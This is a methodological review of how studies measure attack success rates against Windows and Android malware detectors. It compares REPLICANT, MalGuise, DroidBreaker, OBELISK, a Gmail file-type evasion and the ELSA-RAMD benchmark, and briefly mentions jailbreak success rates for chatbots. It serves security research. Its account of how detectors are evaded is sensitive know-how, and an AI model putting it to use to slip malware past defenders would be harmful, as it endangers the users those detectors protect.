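An altered network intrusion still works if it achieves its purpose on the target machine. Checking the arithmetic of a flow record is only as strong a test as checking that an app can be rebuilt. A stronger test would send the altered traffic across an isolated network and observe the target. For the Slowloris attack on web servers, this would mean checking whether other users can still reach the server. An adversarial attack that alters only the flow statistics produces no traffic to send, so its functional rate can't be measured.

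An altered attack may also work only to a degree. Suppose an intruder slows down a password-guessing attack to avoid a detector that looks for rapid connections. A million guesses take less than three hours at 100 a second, but more than eleven days at one a second. The slower attack can still guess passwords, but it may be useless if the password changes every week. A functional rate for traffic therefore needs a minimum level of performance, such as a number of guesses per day or a length of time the server stays unavailable.

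For phishing, an automated test can load the altered page in a browser, compare its appearance with the original's and check that the form still sends its contents to the same place. But the page must also still convince its victims, so Scano and colleagues' argument that an altered app only has to get past the detector, not look plausible to an analyst, doesn't apply here. An edit that doubles the share of pages that get through but halves the share of visitors who enter a password gains the phisher nothing. Only a test with people can measure how many visitors still enter a password, and comparing screenshots is at best a substitute.

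## What an attack success rate counts

The functional rate, which Scano and colleagues use to correct their results, determines which evasions should count as successes. Several other choices can affect the percentage just as much. In its simplest form,

attack success rate (ASR) = samples that evade detection ÷ samples attacked

Researchers choose which samples to attack, how to label them, where to set the detector's threshold, how many tries each sample gets and how much the attack may change it. Each choice can raise or lower the ASR even when the attack itself is no better or worse.

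### Samples that the detector had already missed

Every detector misses some malware even without an attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that papers differ on whether the classifier must have labelled the original input correctly for an altered version to count as an adversarial example.

An attack success rate can change considerably depending on whether it counts files that the detector had missed before the attack. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors of three malware families with MAB-Malware and divided the number of evasions by all the files they submitted. For a family called Strab, the attack evaded the undefended detector 77.36% of the time. The published Strab percentages fit a test set of 53 malicious files, of which 41 evaded detection.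 But the detector had found only 89% of the original files, or 47. The published definition leaves unclear whether the 41 evasions include the six files that the detector had already missed. If they don't, the attack defeated 41 of the 47 detections, or 87%. If they do, it defeated 35 of 47, or 74%.

Dividing by only the files the detector had detected removes this ambiguity but creates another problem when researchers compare detectors. Suppose two detectors, A and B, are tested on the same 1,000 pieces of malware, and A detects everything B detects plus 300 more.

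| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Lost to the attack, out of the detector's own detections | 300 (33%) | 150 (25%) |
| Lost to the attack, out of the 600 that both detect | 90 (15%) | 150 (25%) |
| Still detected under attack, out of all 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 450 (45%) |

B looks more robust when each classifier is judged on its own detections, but A looks more robust on the 600 samples that both detect. The ranking reverses because the attack succeeds on 210 of the 300 samples that only A detects. Such samples often score only just above the threshold, so a small change is enough to hide them. B missed all 300 before the attack, so its denominator excludes them and its ASR looks better.

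### The common malware set

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, avoid this reversal by attacking only the malware that every model in the comparison detects at the same false positive rate. They call these samples the common malware set.

Li and colleagues start from AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to cope with drift. It converts each program into an image, which a neural network classifies. Every month, the network trains on labelled files from an older period and 500 labelled files from the latest month. A second network learns to distinguish the older files from the newer ones by their internal features, and the detector learns features that make this difficult. Li and colleagues took their older malware from March to May 2024 and tested each monthly update on the following month's malware, from August to December.

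They then continued training AdvDA on adversarial examples, producing eight versions. Six were trained on PGD examples, which alter the image's pixels and need not correspond to any real program. The other two were trained on examples from MalGuise, which edits the program itself and has access only to the detector's score. Including the undefended detector, there were nine models. Li and colleagues set each model's threshold to give false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and found the common set separately for each rate and month. These sets contained 54 to 541 files.

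The table gives averages over the five months and three false positive rates. Its PGD rows show the versions trained on altered copies of both older and recent samples.

| Adversarial examples in training | ASR of PGD, up to 8/255 per pixel | ASR of MalGuise | Malware detected without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, up to 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, up to 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
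| MalGuise, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, older and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training against one attack gave little or no protection against the other. The two defenses also needed different training data. Against PGD at 2/255, altering the older samples as well as the recent ones cut the ASR from 28.6% to 3.2%. Doing the same against MalGuise cut the ASR only from 5.1% to 3.2%, while the detector lost more than half its ability to find unaltered malware and the time needed each month rose from 0.76 to 18.4 hours. Li and colleagues suggest that PGD's changes carry over from one file to another, whereas MalGuise's are specific to each program.

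MalGuise's 12.9% success rate against the undefended detector is surprisingly low. Li and colleagues attribute it to the image network, which responds weakly to small local changes. The common set may also have contributed, because it keeps the malware that all nine models detect most confidently. As a check, Li and colleagues ran MalGuise on the same files against MalConv, the detector that reads raw bytes, and more than 90% evaded it. So the files are not hard to disguise in general, but they may still be unusually hard to disguise from AdvDA and its variants.

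### What the common set leaves out

One objection to a common set is that it discards the samples on which the detectors differ. It cannot be larger than the set of samples the weakest model detects. In Li and colleagues' study, the weakest model found 31.3% of the malware on average, so the comparison left out at least two-thirds of the malware for all nine models. Adding a tenth, even weaker model would change the attack success rates against the other nine, even though those models had not changed.

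Li and colleagues report the share of malware that each model detects without an attack, which shows the weakness of the model with the lowest MalGuise ASR. But these detection rates don't fully correct the comparison. In the invented example, A detects 90% of the malware and loses 15% of the common set. Multiplying 90% by 85% suggests that A still detects 76.5% of all malware under attack, but the correct figure is 60%.

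The missing figure is the one in the last row of that example:

share still detected under attack = (share detected before) × (1 − ASR on the detector's own detections)

Under attack, detector A still catches 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60 of all the malware, and B catches 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. Robust accuracy in the image benchmarks is similar, since it also counts images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack as errors. Calculating this share requires attacking everything that each detector finds. Li and colleagues attacked only the common set, so the share can't be calculated from their results. A study that reports both the attack success rate on the common set and this share shows how two detectors handle the same malware and how much malware each would still catch.

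### The threshold

A lower false positive rate requires a higher threshold, so the attacker doesn't have to reduce a sample's score as much to evade detection. Under the same attack, one of Li and colleagues' PGD-trained models missed 40% of the common set at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%.

The common set of files also changed between those figures. In September, for example, it had 54 files at the lowest false positive rate and 317 at the highest. The smaller set contains only the most confidently detected malware, which should be harder to disguise, so the threshold would probably have had an even larger effect on a fixed set of files.

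### How many antivirus engines make a file malware

Labels affect the ASR too, because they determine what the detector learns and which files the researchers attack. In *REPLICANT*'s main experiments, an app counted as malware if at least two antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it. A second set of experiments required four, with the same attacks and the same limit of 20 queries. *REPLICANT* also tests its attacks on malware that every detector in the comparison finds.

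| Attack | Mean ASR, two engines | Mean ASR, four engines |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 78.8% | 94.1% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | 65.2% | 83.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 82.0% |
| EvadeDroid | 56.6% | 78.2% |
| Random choice | 59.4% | 81.8% |

Random choice under the stricter rule did better than REPLICANT under the looser one. If two groups had published those results separately, a reader could easily have concluded that random choice was the stronger attack.

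*REPLICANT* attributes the rise to an easier detection task. Apps that four engines flag are more clearly malicious, and the share of 2022 malware that the detectors missed fell from 63.8% to 46.9%. More malware therefore entered the test set. The substitute detectors that the attacker trains also became better guides to the real targets.

The second reason can't explain the whole rise, because the ASR of random choice, which doesn't use a substitute, rose by 22.4 points, more than REPLICANT's 15.3. A larger test set raises the ASR only if the added samples are easier to disguise. They may well be, if some detectors previously missed them and now only just catch them. Detectors trained on the new labels may also be easier to evade, but the published results don't separate these effects.

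The age of the malware affects ASR in a similar way. REPLICANT's ASR was 70.0% on malware from the year of the target's training data and 95.4% on malware from three years later. The detectors already missed 95.0% of the later malware without any attack, so the higher ASR applies to at most about 5% of it.

### Queries and repeated attempts

An attack with more tries has more chances to succeed. If each try evades the detector with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

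1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An attack that succeeds on 5% of tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that research on attacks that make chatbots answer harmful requests had compared success rates based on different numbers of tries. One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

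The average success rate at one query budget is not enough to calculate the rate at another. If half the samples have a 10% chance of evading the detector on each try and the other half can never evade it, the average for one try is again 5%. After 20 tries, only 44% have evaded it, and the rate can never exceed 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect in tests of a chatbot. Across most settings, the success rate for one attempt stayed near 20%, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose as the chance of success was spread over more requests.

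Query budgets also affect the comparison in *REPLICANT*, where the learned policy had a 78.8% success rate and samples prepared in advance on a substitute had 43.3%. The policy had up to 20 queries, while each prepared sample had one try. The policy overtook the prepared samples within three queries on average, so it is the better choice for an attacker who can keep trying. An attacker with only one attempt would generally do better with a prepared sample.

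### One attack or the best of several

When researchers run several attacks, they can report a success rate for each or a combined rate, which counts a sample as lost if any attack succeeds on it. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes an addition to a library of image attacks, shows how much the separate and combined rates can differ. If ten attacks each succeed on a different tenth of the samples, each has a rate of 10%, but the combined rate is 100%. In general, n attacks can have a combined rate of 100% even if each succeeds on only 1/n of the samples.

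AutoAttack uses the combined count, which suits the question of whether a detector can be evaded at all. It can be unfair for comparing attacks, because ten attacks with 20 queries each use 200 queries per sample. Repeated runs of one random attack raise the same issue. *REPLICANT* runs its random baseline five times and averages the results. If a random attack evaded the detector half the time on each sample, the average would be 50%, but counting a sample as evaded if any of five independent runs succeeded would give 97%.

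### The perturbation budget and the curve behind the number

The ASR also rises with the amount of change an attack may make (the perturbation budget), and it can rise faster for some detectors than for others. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, plot the error under attack against the perturbation budget and call the result a robustness curve. They compared four ways of training a robust image classifier on CIFAR-10. With changes of up to 1/255 per colour value, ordinary adversarial training had the lowest error of the four, 38%. At 8/255 it had the highest, 92%, while one of the other methods had an error of 73%.

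A study that tested only one of those budgets would have found a clear winner, but which classifier won would have depended on the budget. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two separate sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers so that the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one set and the second is more robust at every budget in the other. They also reviewed 22 papers on robustness from three leading machine learning conferences and found that 12 gave results for a single budget.

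ASR can rise steeply with the perturbation budget. Against Li and colleagues' detector trained on PGD examples of up to 2/255, attacks of that size succeeded on only 3.2% of the common set, but attacks of up to 8/255 succeeded on 75.9%. Ponte and colleagues measure the detection rate over a range of budgets for the same reason. ASR also depends on the query budget, as the comparison between REPLICANT's policy and the prepared samples shows, and a plot of ASR against queries lets readers find the result for the limit they care about.

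### Statistical uncertainty

Even with all these choices fixed, a different sample of malware would give a somewhat different ASR. After several rounds of attack and retraining, Jurečková and colleagues' detectors had evasion rates of 0% for two malware families and 1.89% for Strab. The percentages fit test sets of about 48, 50 and 53 malicious files, so 1.89% is a single file. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate reaches 7% with no evasions in 48 files, and 10% with one in 53. The drop from the undefended detectors' rates of between 77% and 96% is far too large to be chance, but the test sets are too small to show a real difference between 0% and 1.89%.

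The same file also accounts for the rise in the average number of queries per successful evasion on Strab from 31 to 3,118, which Jurečková and colleagues present as a large increase in the attacker's effort. It was the only file that evaded the final detector, so 3,118 is the number of queries for that file alone. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the ASR would have been 0%.

Training also adds randomness. A neural network starts from random values, so two detectors with the same design and data can differ in robustness. Researchers control this with a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run, and repeat the experiment with several seeds. *REPLICANT* uses ten seeds, each of which changes the starting values, the division of the training data, the attacker's training and, as a result, the test set. The mean ASR is 78.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 1.2 points,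 so the attack's lead over the others is very unlikely to come from a lucky run.

Li and colleagues instead report how much their results varied between months. MalGuise's ASR against the undefended detector averaged 12.9%, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 8.8 points. With only five months of data, the 95% interval for the long-run average is roughly 2% to 24%, if the months are treated as independent. The two MalGuise-trained models averaged 5.1% and 3.2%, a gap that is also small compared with the monthly variation. Comparing them month by month is more informative, and the model with the lower average had the lowest ASR in 12 of 15 combinations of month and false positive rate. However, these 15 results are not independent, because the three false positive rates in each month share many of the same files.

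A confidence interval reflects only what varied between the runs. *REPLICANT* used the same labelling rule for all ten seeds, so its margin of 1.2 points doesn't include the effect of that rule. Changing the rule moved the result by more than twelve times that margin.

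## Comparing attack results across studies

Attack success rates (ASRs) from two papers show which attack is stronger only if both papers used the same data, target detector, access to the target, capability set, budget and test of whether altered samples still work. If one paper reports an ASR of 84% and another reports 74% for a different attack, but any of these conditions differ, the ten-point gap may have nothing to do with the attacks.

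In *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Dasgupta and Osman (2021) review earlier attacks on Windows malware detectors. The reported success rates include 75% to 91% against random forests, more than 80% against a commercial antivirus tool and nearly 100% against MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes. Because the papers used different malware and detectors, these figures can't show which attack is best. Dasgupta and Osman therefore ran three attacks on MalConv themselves, using malware from one public dataset. The most effective attack changed bytes in the header, at the start of the file.

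Even that ranking may not hold for other detectors. Earlier work had found that detectors like MalConv rely mainly on header bytes, so a header attack targets MalConv's greatest weakness. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) remove the header from every file before passing it to their version of MalConv, so that the network has to rely on the rest of the program. An attack that changes only header bytes can't affect that version, although both papers call their target MalConv.

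### One attack, three success rates

In 2026, two groups tested AdvDroidZero, the score-guided tree search, against nearly the same kind of Android detector. Scano and colleagues ran it against DREBIN with up to 40 queries per app, and it evaded detection on 84% of the apps from one dataset and 31% of those from another. *REPLICANT* reports a 73.5% evasion rate with up to 20 queries against a linear support vector machine (SVM), the type of model that DREBIN uses.

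How well the results agree depends on the dataset. The figures of 84% and 73.5% are fairly close, and the smaller budget seems to explain the lower one. But with the budgets equal at 20 queries, Scano and colleagues report 80% on the first dataset, which is close to 73.5%, and 16% on the second, which is far below it. Many other conditions still differ.

| Condition | Scano and colleagues | *REPLICANT* |
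|---|---|---|
| Training apps | From 2014–2017 or 2017–2019 | Half of those from 2021 or 2022 |
| Attacked malware | From 2018 or 2020–2022 | From the year after the training data |
| Antivirus engines that must flag malware | More than 4 or more than 10 | At least 2 |
| Choice of samples | 100 detected apps per dataset, none of them packed | Apps that all seven detectors find |
| Target | DREBIN with its full set of features | SVMs with three different sets of features, averaged |
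| Answers from the target | Scores | Labels, with scores from a substitute |
| Permitted changes | Taken from 100 benign apps by AdvDroidZero's own code | 662 changes, reconstructed from fragments that others had collected |
| Query budget | 40 | 20 |
| Validity | Built the apps and tested a sample of them | Calculated each change's effect on the features |

The gap between 84% and 31% is the easier one to examine, because Scano and colleagues changed only the data and labels. In *REPLICANT*, a stricter labelling rule raised AdvDroidZero's success rate by about 20 points. That result would have led us to expect a higher success rate on Scano and colleagues' newer dataset, which has the stricter rule, but the rate there was 53 points lower.

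The detector's threshold doesn't seem to explain the fall either. Of the apps that DREBIN flagged, about 27% were benign in the older dataset and 2% in the newer one. The difference suggests a higher threshold in the newer dataset, though a different mix of malware and benign apps could account for part of it. A higher threshold should make evasion easier. Scano and colleagues' own attack, DroidBreaker, evaded the detector on 94% of the apps in the older dataset and 96% in the newer one, so the newer detector wasn't harder to evade in general, and something about the newer data made AdvDroidZero in particular less effective.

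The effect of the query budget also depends on the data. Doubling the budget from 20 to 40 queries raised the success rate by four percentage points in the older dataset and by 15 in the newer one, where the rate nearly doubled. A result for 20 queries therefore can't be converted into one for 40 by a general rule.

The two studies also disagree about which detector is harder to evade. SecSVM, the version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, should be harder. In *REPLICANT*, AdvDroidZero evaded SecSVM 53.6% of the time, about 20 points less often than it evaded the ordinary SVM. In Scano and colleagues' tests, it evaded SecSVM slightly more often than DREBIN (89% vs. 84% on the older dataset and 33% vs. 31% on the newer one). With 100 apps per test, gaps this small could be due to chance, but a 20-point advantage for SecSVM would probably have been visible.

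The DroidBreaker and REPLICANT studies both include AdvDroidZero, but they ran it under different conditions. In one study it had the target's scores and its own changes, and in the other it had a substitute's scores and a reconstructed set of changes. DroidBreaker's margins over AdvDroidZero on DREBIN (10 points in one dataset and 65 in the other) therefore can't be compared with REPLICANT's margin of 25.6 points on the linear SVM.

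Comparing the two newer attacks directly is no more reliable. DroidBreaker's 94% on DREBIN is below REPLICANT's 99.1% on the linear SVM but above REPLICANT's overall average of 78.8%, so a reader could use these figures to rank either attack first.

### An experiment under equal conditions

The obvious remedy is to run all the attacks again under one set of conditions. *REPLICANT* does this for Android on a very large scale, with seven detectors and three feature spaces of between 379 and 11,912 features. The attacker trains a substitute detector and then attacks a target that learned from different apps. The substitute and the target can each be any of the seven detectors, use any of the three feature spaces and come from either of two training years. The number of pairs is therefore

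7² × 3² × 2² = 1,764

The experiment repeats each pair with ten random seeds. The 42 pairs most favourable to the attacker are those in which the substitute and the target have the same design, feature space and training year, and differ only in the apps they were trained on. The table gives the results for a limit of 20 queries. *REPLICANT* uses the name APG for Pierazzi and colleagues' transplantation attack.

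| Attack | Mean ASR, 42 matched pairs | Mean ASR, all 1,764 pairs | Mean queries per sample, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| APG | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random choice | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

Random choice learns nothing, yet across all pairs it beat EvadeDroid and came within about two percentage points of AdvDroidZero and six of APG. In the matched pairs, it beat APG against two of the seven detectors. Against one of those two, a neural network called RAMDA, it succeeded 82.6% of the time, compared with 64.5% for APG.

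If a new search method succeeds 62% of the time and random choice among the same code fragments succeeds 59% of the time, the method adds only three percentage points. Some of the gains in earlier Android papers may therefore have come from better fragments rather than better searches. This remains a suspicion because the random attack ran under REPLICANT's conditions, not those of the earlier papers.

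Random choice also had an advantage over AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid, which query the target after every change. Random choice has an even chance of querying after each change, so it averages two changes per query. With 20 queries, it can try about 40 changes, while the other two can try 20. If adding benign code usually helps, the extra changes could make up for choosing them badly.

### Where the conditions were not equal

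The other attacks shared a capability set of between 1,739 and 4,804 changes, depending on the feature space, but AdvDroidZero had 662. *REPLICANT* justifies this exception with a smaller test on DREBIN's features, in which AdvDroidZero did worse when more changes were available.

| Attack | Mean ASR with 662 changes | Mean ASR with the full set |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDroidZero | 51.8% | 34.7% |
| REPLICANT | 76.6% | 95.5% |

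The main experiment in effect compares AdvDroidZero's 51.8% with REPLICANT's 95.5%, a lead of 43.7 points for REPLICANT. When both attacks have the same 662 changes, the lead is 24.8 points. The other 18.9 points come from the larger set of changes. One could fairly credit REPLICANT's search for these points, since AdvDroidZero's search couldn't use the extra changes, but they wouldn't help an attacker with only 662 changes.

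The amount of training also differed. To test the design of its agent, *REPLICANT* adapts five learning attacks from Windows research to Android. The best two, MEME (73.2% across all pairs) and MAB-Malware (71.2%), did better than the three earlier Android attacks.

REPLICANT's agent trained on 25,000 simulated attacks, while three of the Windows attacks trained on 1,000 and MEME had a budget of 6,144 individual steps. Taking MEME's budget from its own paper is a reasonable way to represent a published attack. It is less suitable for comparing agent designs, because some of REPLICANT's 5.6-point lead over MEME may come from the extra training.

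### Attacks without their usual scores

The target returned only labels, so AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid had to use the substitute's scores, as did APG, which normally has full access to the model. REPLICANT was designed to work with labels, so this rule did not put it at a disadvantage. Although all the attackers had the same access, the rule suited REPLICANT much better than the other attacks.

In the matched pairs, the substitute's scores should be a fairly good guide to the target's. EvadeDroid did 13.1 points better in these pairs than across all pairs, and APG did 12.5 points better, so unreliable scores from the substitute seem to have weakened both attacks considerably. AdvDroidZero did no better in the matched pairs, where it also failed to beat random choice. An unreliable substitute is therefore probably not the main reason for its low result, although the target's own scores might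 still have helped it.

MAB-Malware is a fairer comparison because it needs only labels. Across all pairs, REPLICANT led MAB-Malware by 7.6 points and AdvDroidZero by 17.3. The smaller lead is a better estimate of what REPLICANT's search adds for an attacker who never sees scores, though the difference in training may also have contributed to that lead.

*REPLICANT* defends the label-only rule as more realistic because outsiders seldom see a detector's scores. This is a good reason to use the rule to judge which attack would be most useful to an outsider. But a company testing its own detector can see the scores, so the label-only ranking may put the wrong attack first for that purpose. The paper also includes tests with full access to the target, but only for REPLICANT and APG, so readers can't tell how AdvDroidZero or EvadeDroid would have ranked with the scores they were designed to use.

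### Results without built apps

The experiment calculated each fragment's effect on the features but never built the altered apps. The attacks followed some rules from the original transplantation code. For example, they could not combine fragments whose code conflicted, and no fragment could bring more than three permissions or 60 classes. These rules exclude some impossible combinations but don't guarantee that the finished app would run. When Scano and colleagues built apps with the same kind of transplantation, many failed, and the apps contained features that nobody had predicted.

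Unpredicted features may do less harm to REPLICANT than to an attack that prepares its samples in advance. A real attacker would submit the built app and see the detector's actual label for it, and could then extract the features again before choosing the next change. Broken apps are a more serious problem, because the attacker can't tell from the label that an app has stopped working.

Failures could also change the ranking. Suppose each fragment independently leaves the app working 95% of the time. An attack that adds three fragments produces a working app 86% of the time, and one that adds ten does so 60% of the time. If both attacks evade the detector on 80% of samples, their corrected success rates are 69% and 48%. Rankings based on calculated features are therefore safest when the attacks make similar numbers of changes from the same set.

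Building all the apps would have been impractical at this scale, but building a sample would have been feasible. Scano and colleagues spent four minutes on each altered app and its original. At that rate, 100 altered apps from each of the experiment's five attacks, with their originals, would take about 33 hours on one phone. That sample would be much too small to correct each of the 1,764 pairs, but it would show whether one attack breaks far more apps than another.

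### From a model to a deployed product

Readers can also mistake a success rate against a model for a success rate against the product that contains it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify the types of attached files. Magika helps direct each file to a suitable scanner, such as one for PDF files or one for Windows programs, but doesn't itself decide whether the file is malicious. If it misidentifies a malicious PDF, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect threats in PDFs.

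Magika's code was public, and Gmail used the same model at the time, so the researchers had white-box access to it. The model reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. In tests on seven common formats, changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of the files, and with more changes the attack always succeeded. The changes kept each file in a valid format.

The 90% is the share of files that Magika misidentified, not the share of malware that got through Gmail. For the whole system, the study reports one proof of concept, a malicious PDF that the researchers sent to their own account with Google's permission. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't already recognise. They also had to get it past older file-identification tools and remove its extension, because Gmail appeared to send anything labelled as a PDF straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the file, which still opened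 on one version of Linux, though a recipient on another system might have had to restore the extension first.

One success proves that the attack could get through the whole system, but it doesn't give a success rate. Each further condition also makes the attack less useful to a criminal. Google has since replaced the model in Gmail with a version whose details are secret, so neither result describes the current product. Secrecy alone considerably reduces the success rate. When the researchers prepared their changes on a single model trained separately from the target, changing ten bytes succeeded only 35% of the time, although preparing the changes on many models at once raised the rate again.

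### A detector with several layers

Because production systems are hard to study from outside, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a research system, OBELISK, modelled on what antivirus companies have disclosed about their products. OBELISK first checks a file against 236 signature rules, which look for known patterns, and a list of trusted programs. If these checks are inconclusive, a model built from decision trees analyses the file without running it. If the result is still uncertain, the file is run in an emulator and a neural network classifies its behaviour.

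Testing one layer alone can make the whole system look weaker than it is, because another layer may stop the altered file. It can also make the system look stronger than it is, because an attacker can concentrate on the few samples that get past every layer. To examine both effects, Ponte and colleagues considered attackers with four levels of knowledge of OBELISK's internals. One knows nothing, one knows only the signatures, one knows only the decision-tree model, and one knows both. Each attacker alters the same 700 malware samples, by adding benign sections with Demetrio and colleagues' GAMMA or by appending bytes to the file.

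In the standard version of OBELISK, the signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them, and about 25% when the attacker did. Whether the attacker knew the decision-tree model made little difference. Much of the extra protection probably came from the attacks themselves, because the benign sections that GAMMA adds can trigger a signature. Nearly half of the unaltered test files were malware, and the signatures correctly classified only about 13% of all the files, so they can't have recognised much more than a quarter of the unaltered malware. An attack that does very well against the decision-tree model alone may therefore trigger the much simpler signatures.

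The ranking of systems also depended on whether they were under attack. One version of OBELISK accepts a file as benign if its decision-tree model puts the chance of malware below about 3.7%. Without an attack, this version found about 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, and it was one of the fastest. Under attack, it was among the least robust, because files that scored below the threshold never reached the emulator. The standard version emulates every file that the first two layers don't flag. It was the most robust against almost all the attackers, but it took at least four seconds per file on average.

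A success rate also doesn't measure how much an attack slows the system down. Files that get past the first two layers must go through the emulator, which takes about eight seconds per file, so the attacks caused delays even when the system eventually caught them.

These results are still an optimistic estimate of OBELISK's security. The attacker prepares each file against the first layers, or against a substitute, and then tries it on the whole system. A search that queried the complete system would be at least as effective, but slow. If every query reached the emulator, at 8.1 seconds each, 500 queries would take over an hour per sample, and 700 samples would take about 33 days on one machine. Ponte and colleagues also had no usable attack on the behavioural model. The signatures date from April 2025 and the test malware from April 2022, so the rule writers had three years to learn about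 such malware.

Salman and colleagues found a similar gap between attacking one detector and attacking several. Their attack rewrites a program's instructions without changing what it does. They used it separately against MalConv, a random forest and a detector that compares fingerprints of parts of a file. Files altered to evade one detector were generally poor at evading the other two, so a majority vote among the three caught many of them. An attacker who knew about the vote would target two detectors at once, which Salman and colleagues expect to require many more changes. The majority vote's good result therefore applies to an attacker who targets only one detector.

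Tests on commercial scanners need a control, too. Scano and colleagues submitted 100 malicious apps to about 70 antivirus engines through VirusTotal, before and after altering them with DroidBreaker. The average share of engines that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%. Signing the original apps with a new certificate, which changes each file's digital fingerprint but not its code, by itself lowered the share to 22%. For a malware family called Joker, an average of 23 engines flagged the original apps, 14 flagged the re-signed ones and eight flagged the altered ones, so re-signing accounted for more than half of the drop.

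The VirusTotal result counts the engines that flag an app, so it is also not an attack success rate. Halving that count doesn't mean that half the apps evade detection. Whether a user is still protected depends on which engine they use.

### What carries over from one study to another

A valid evasion proves that the tested version of the detector has a weakness, and a second study with a different dataset or a lower success rate can't disprove it. The single PDF that Gmail delivered proved such a weakness. It didn't show how many other files would have got through, but it was enough to justify changing the product.

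Rankings within one study are somewhat informative because the attacks faced the same or similar conditions. They are more reliable if the order stays the same when the conditions change. In Scano and colleagues' tests, DroidBreaker beat AdvDroidZero in all seven combinations of detector and dataset, and at all four query budgets. Its lead at 40 queries ranged from 7 to 65 points, so the order is much more reliable than any one estimate of the gap. By contrast, EvadeDroid beat AdvDroidZero by about eight points in REPLICANT's matched pairs but lost to it by about five across all pairs, so a study that included only one of these settings would have reported a clear winner.

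In both studies, the researchers' own attack performed best. This matters less for APG, because Pierazzi worked on both APG and REPLICANT and is unlikely to have run his own earlier attack badly through lack of familiarity. The same ranking from an independent group would add more confidence than more seeds run in the same laboratory.

A new study could also make its results easier to compare with older ones by first repeating an old attack under the original conditions. If it gets roughly the original figure, readers know that the attack is working properly. The researchers can then change one condition at a time. For AdvDroidZero, they would first reproduce the 80% that Scano and colleagues measured at 20 queries, then replace the target's scores with a substitute's, and only then change the dataset or the permitted modifications. Readers can't work out the effect of each step from the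 existing figures of 80%, 16% and 73.5%.

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, even within one study. In REPLICANT's matched pairs, the hardest detector to evade was DRMD, which was trained by reinforcement learning. AdvDroidZero evaded it only 14.5% of the time, and the best of the earlier Android attacks reached 34.0%, but REPLICANT evaded it 90.2% of the time. DRMD was the most robust of the seven detectors against both AdvDroidZero and REPLICANT, but its lead over the next best was 39 percentage points against AdvDroidZero and three against REPLICANT.

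## Shared benchmarks for Windows and Android malware detectors

A benchmark that uses the same attacks and data for every detector removes most of the differences that make separate studies hard to compare. Malware researchers have built a few, though none is as established as RobustBench. An early one, ALFA-group's *Robust Malware Detection Challenge*, accompanied a 2019 workshop. Entrants either built a Windows malware detector or attacked one whose details were secret. The organisers scored each detector by its result against the strongest of a set of attacks, an approach similar to AutoAttack's. But the data contained only feature vectors recording which functions each program imported, so entrants couldn't check whether an altered vector matched a working program.

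Two more recent benchmarks attack real programs as well as or instead of feature vectors. ELSA-RAMD covers Android and EXE-Bench covers Windows.

### The ELSA-RAMD competition

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, is an EU-backed research network. Its Robust Android Malware Detection benchmark (ELSA-RAMD) ran as a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, in April 2025. *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, by Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, describes three tracks, any of which teams could enter. Track 1 tests detectors against attacks on feature vectors, Track 2 tests them against attacks on the apps themselves, and Track 3 measures drift without any attack.

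ELSA provided 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 for training. The test set for the two attack tracks contains 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to mid-2022, so it tests detectors against drift and attacks together. An app counts as benign if no antivirus engine on VirusTotal flags it, and as malicious if at least ten do. ELSA leaves out apps with one to nine detections, which removes many of the hardest cases. Because sharing malware is restricted, ELSA publishes extracted features and the apps' identifiers, which researchers can use to download the apps from AndroZoo.

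Detectors must use machine learning and may not run the apps or rely on signatures or lists of known files. In the attack tracks, they may flag at most 1% of the benign apps. Entrants run the official attack code on their own detectors, upload the results and provide the code needed to reproduce them. On RobustBench, the maintainers run the evaluation.

This arrangement gives entrants the test apps and the attack while they are still designing their detectors. Entrants can also tell which test apps are malicious, because the benign and malicious ones come in separate sets. The rules allow training only on the training data, but a team could still choose its thresholds or settings by looking at test results.

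### How the attacks work

The fullest description of the attacks is in *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), a paper about the detector that won Track 1. Both attack tracks use a genetic algorithm designed to lower the detector's score.

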